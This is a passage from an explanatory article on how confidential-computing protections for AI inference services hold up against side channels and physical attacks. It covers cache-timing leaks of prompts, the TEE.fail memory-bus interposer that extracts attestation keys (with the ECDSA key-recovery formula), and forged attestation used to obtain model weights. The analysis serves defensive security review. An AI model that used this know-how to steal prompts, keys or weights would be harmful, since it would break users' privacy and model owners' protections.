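Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that user data is available to nobody else, "including Google". It doesn't mention side channels, but a host administrator who recovered a prompt from cache timings would break that promise. Google says administrators can't run arbitrary commands on these machines, and that each machine must prove it is running approved software. These controls could keep out a tool like *TDXRay*, but Google checks the machines against its own internal list. Users have to trust that list until Google lets outside experts inspect the evidence,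 which it plans to do.

Meta includes its own employees among the possible attackers. Its white paper says the main attack left to a malicious hypervisor is denial of service. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's note that AMD excludes side channels. The paper says operators can address side channels with other controls and, in some cases, with software designed to resist them.

Several of Meta's measures address attacks described earlier. The service discards a prompt's intermediate results when the request ends, which rules out the prompt-cache attack. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks access to the GPU's performance counters. Meta still exports GPU power and utilisation readings, but at a time resolution it considers safe. A reading every few seconds would reveal much less than the rapid readings *DeepTheft* relied on.

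Several of Meta's users share one virtual machine, but they can only send requests and can't run their own programs on it. So one user can't use Flush+Reload or Prime+Probe against another in the ordinary way. The promise is much weaker against Meta's own host software, which can observe the virtual machine from outside.

### What outside reviewers tested

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review that six Trail of Bits consultants carried out for Meta in February 2025. They found two steps in Meta's tokenizer whose memory accesses depend on the text: splitting the message into pieces and looking up those pieces in a hash table. The hash function had no secret key, which made it easier to work out a token from the memory accesses.

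They rated the problem "informational", meaning it posed no immediate risk, and did not attempt an attack. They suggested disabling SMT, changing the hash function for every message, or running the tokenizer on the user's phone. Meta disabled SMT and said it would keep following the research, but the final report in August 2025 still listed the problem as unresolved.

In hindsight, the rating looks too low. *TDXRay* showed that a host could recover prompts from this kind of lookup, although it used Intel processors and a different tokenizer. Disabling SMT would not stop a host that pauses the guest and checks the cache between lookups. Using a new hash function for every message would help more, because an attacker who spent hours mapping the table could not reuse the map. Running the tokenizer on the phone would remove these lookups from the server.

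Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the service's privacy model. The tokenizer problem evidently wasn't among them. Meta's anonymous routing limits the harm, since an insider who recovered a message might not know who sent it. But private messages often contain names, and those would leak too.

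Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service. Their detailed work covered encryption, the public log, the front-end server's code and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. For the component that runs the model, it covered attestation and encryption. They found a timing side channel in the relay that could reveal the sender of a request rather than its contents. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users adds noise, according to The Hacker News (2025).

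Apple's outside assurance is an audit of procedures, not a test for cache leaks. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of the controls over the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers. Researchers can test for cache leaks themselves, because Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers them a security guide, a virtual test environment and rewards for reporting problems.

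### TEE.fail: an observer on the memory bus

*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, tested these protections against an attacker who can open the server. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general term for enclaves and confidential virtual machines. The researchers placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them, according to SecurityWeek. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. This device cost less than $1,000 and worked with DDR5, the memory in current servers, according to The Hacker News (2025).

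The attack works because Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data into the same ciphertext every time the processor writes it to the same address. If a program writes four secret bits to one address, one after another, and the observer records the ciphertexts A, B, B and A, the bits must be 0110 or 1001. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't hide whether a stored value repeats.

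This is especially dangerous for attestation keys. Intel's attestation key produces ECDSA signatures, which combine a private key *d* with a new secret number *k* for each signature. If *h* is the hash of the signed report, *n* is a public constant and (*r*, *s*) is the published signature, then

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*, so *d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*.

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key and sign false reports from then on.

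The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. Ciphertext hiding, a feature in AMD's newest version, prevents the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it didn't stop a device connected to the memory itself from doing so.

The stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, without the researchers having to read the GPU's memory. A user normally relies on the processor's report to know that a genuine confidential virtual machine has checked the GPU. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign such a report for an ordinary server and run the model there without protection. The user's software would accept the report and send its prompts to the attacker.

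Neither chip maker plans a fix, according to SC Media. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that the company plans none because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. A service that promises to protect users from insiders in its data centres therefore needs defences of its own.

Meta's white paper says that encrypting all of the virtual machine's memory prevents anyone from inspecting it. *TEE.fail* shows that this claim is too strong. Meta's paper also acknowledges that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. Meta relies partly on such fast connections being hard to tap and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. The low cost of the *TEE.fail* device suggests that these obstacles may not last, although GPU memory is much harder to reach because it sits inside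 the chip's package.

Hess and colleagues had already warned that an attacker could extract a key from one AMD chip and use it to impersonate Meta's service. Meta responded by publishing the identities of its processors in the outside log. This makes an unfamiliar chip easier to detect, but the auditors said it didn't fully prove that every listed chip was genuine and untampered with.

Apple keeps a similar public record of the Google Cloud hardware it uses. For components that could expose user data, it also requires proof from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to impersonate a server. Google encrypts memory and restricts access to its data centres, but its document doesn't discuss an insider with an interposer. Hess and colleagues did not test physical side channels, and none of the three services' documents describes a defence against power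 or electromagnetic measurements, such as masking.

### Promises about weights

The three services make their promises to users, not to the owners of models. Meta's list of protected assets includes messages, the virtual machine's trusted software, the host hardware and encryption keys, but not weights. Meta keeps the weights private and publishes only their fingerprint. Google and Apple also promise to protect user data, but Google's document and Apple's announcement don't specifically address stolen weights, so none of these documents is evidence that a model is safe from theft.

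Side channels rank well below ordinary theft as a threat to model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model. Side channels are one of them, and others include stolen passwords, software vulnerabilities, compromised suppliers and bribed or coerced employees. The report's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for insider threats.

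Comparing the speed of the two attacks supports that order. A model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which an intruder could copy over a one-gigabit connection in about two minutes. Recovering the same weights from emissions at *BarraCUDA*'s rate would take tens of thousands of years of computing. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, copying the 14 gigabytes would take almost four hours, which gives a defender more time to notice. Such a limit doesn't stop an attacker from using a probe to measure emissions, but that method is already far slower.

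Attestation matters more when the owner of the weights doesn't control the data centre. In May 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU whose identity has been verified. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published design principles for systems that protect both prompts and weights. These are design proposals, so customers can't learn from them which observers an existing service guards against.

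In such a system, the owner releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation report. An attacker who could forge the report, as *TEE.fail* made possible, might receive the key and so obtain a complete copy of the model. The side channel would then need to leak only one short signing key instead of billions of weights.
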